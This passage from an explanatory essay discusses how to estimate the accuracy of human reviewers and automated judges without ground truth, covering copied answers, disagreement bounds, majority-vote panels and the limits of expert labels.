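|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Half | 95.3% | 95.3% | 76.5% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| *True accuracy* | *90%* | *90%* | *80%* |

The formula counts copied answers as cases where two judges independently found the truth. When the reviewer copies everything, the model appears perfect, and the second reader's estimated accuracy equals her agreement rate with the model. With only three judges, the office couldn't detect the problem, because any three agreement rates like these fit some set of accuracies exactly. A fourth judge would allow some checking. Files that are hard for everyone cause a similar bias, because they make several judges err at once.

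Even without the independence assumption, the rate at which experts disagree puts an upper limit on their accuracy. If two experts disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 90%, though it could be lower. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning and gives the example of MT-Bench, a test of chatbots in which the human experts agreed about 80% of the time.

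### When experts disagree

Each case so far has had a right answer, even if nobody knew it, but some decisions have no answer that all competent people would accept. Whether a home is safe enough for a child to stay, or whether a news article is neutral, depends partly on how the reviewer weighs the facts.

Offices often take a majority vote of experts in such cases, which hides how close the vote was. If a panel of five splits three to two, a reviewer who sides with the two gets the same mark as one whose answer no expert would defend. An office could instead score each reviewer by the share of the panel that chose her answer, or score her only on cases where the panel is nearly unanimous. The first option measures how typical her judgement is. The second is safer, but it excludes the difficult cases, where a careful reviewer may be most useful.

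Another approach uses experts' agreement with one another as a benchmark. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tests automated judges that rate political content for source quality and neutrality. It reports that judges calibrated on expert opinion matched the experts' consensus about as well as experts matched each other, and that uncalibrated models didn't reach that level through prompting alone.

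An office that adapts this test for its reviewers should measure reviewers and experts against the same kind of standard, because a consensus is easier to match than one person. Suppose a right answer does exist, and the reviewer and every expert are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two experts will agree on 68% of yes-or-no cases, but the reviewer will match the majority of a three-expert panel on about 74%. She would seem better than the experts despite being equally accurate. A fairer comparison would measure how often each expert matches the majority of a panel that excludes that expert.

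*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, studies AI tools trained and tested on experts' labels. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how people construct ground truth, the study found that the labels in a medical setting contained experts' "know-what" but not their "know-how". A label records a conclusion, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", but not what doctors do when they are unsure, which might include ordering another scan or asking a colleague. A tool can therefore match the labels well and still disappoint in practice.

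The same gap affects the assessment of reviewers. Suppose three senior caseworkers read the self-employed applicant's file and all mark it "refuse", because the documents support no other decision. In their normal work, any of them might have phoned the applicant, learned that her best month was exceptional, and approved the payment. A reviewer who does this and overrides the model would lose a mark for disagreeing with the panel. To mark the reviewer fairly, assessors would have to tell the panel what she learned or let its members phone the applicant themselves.
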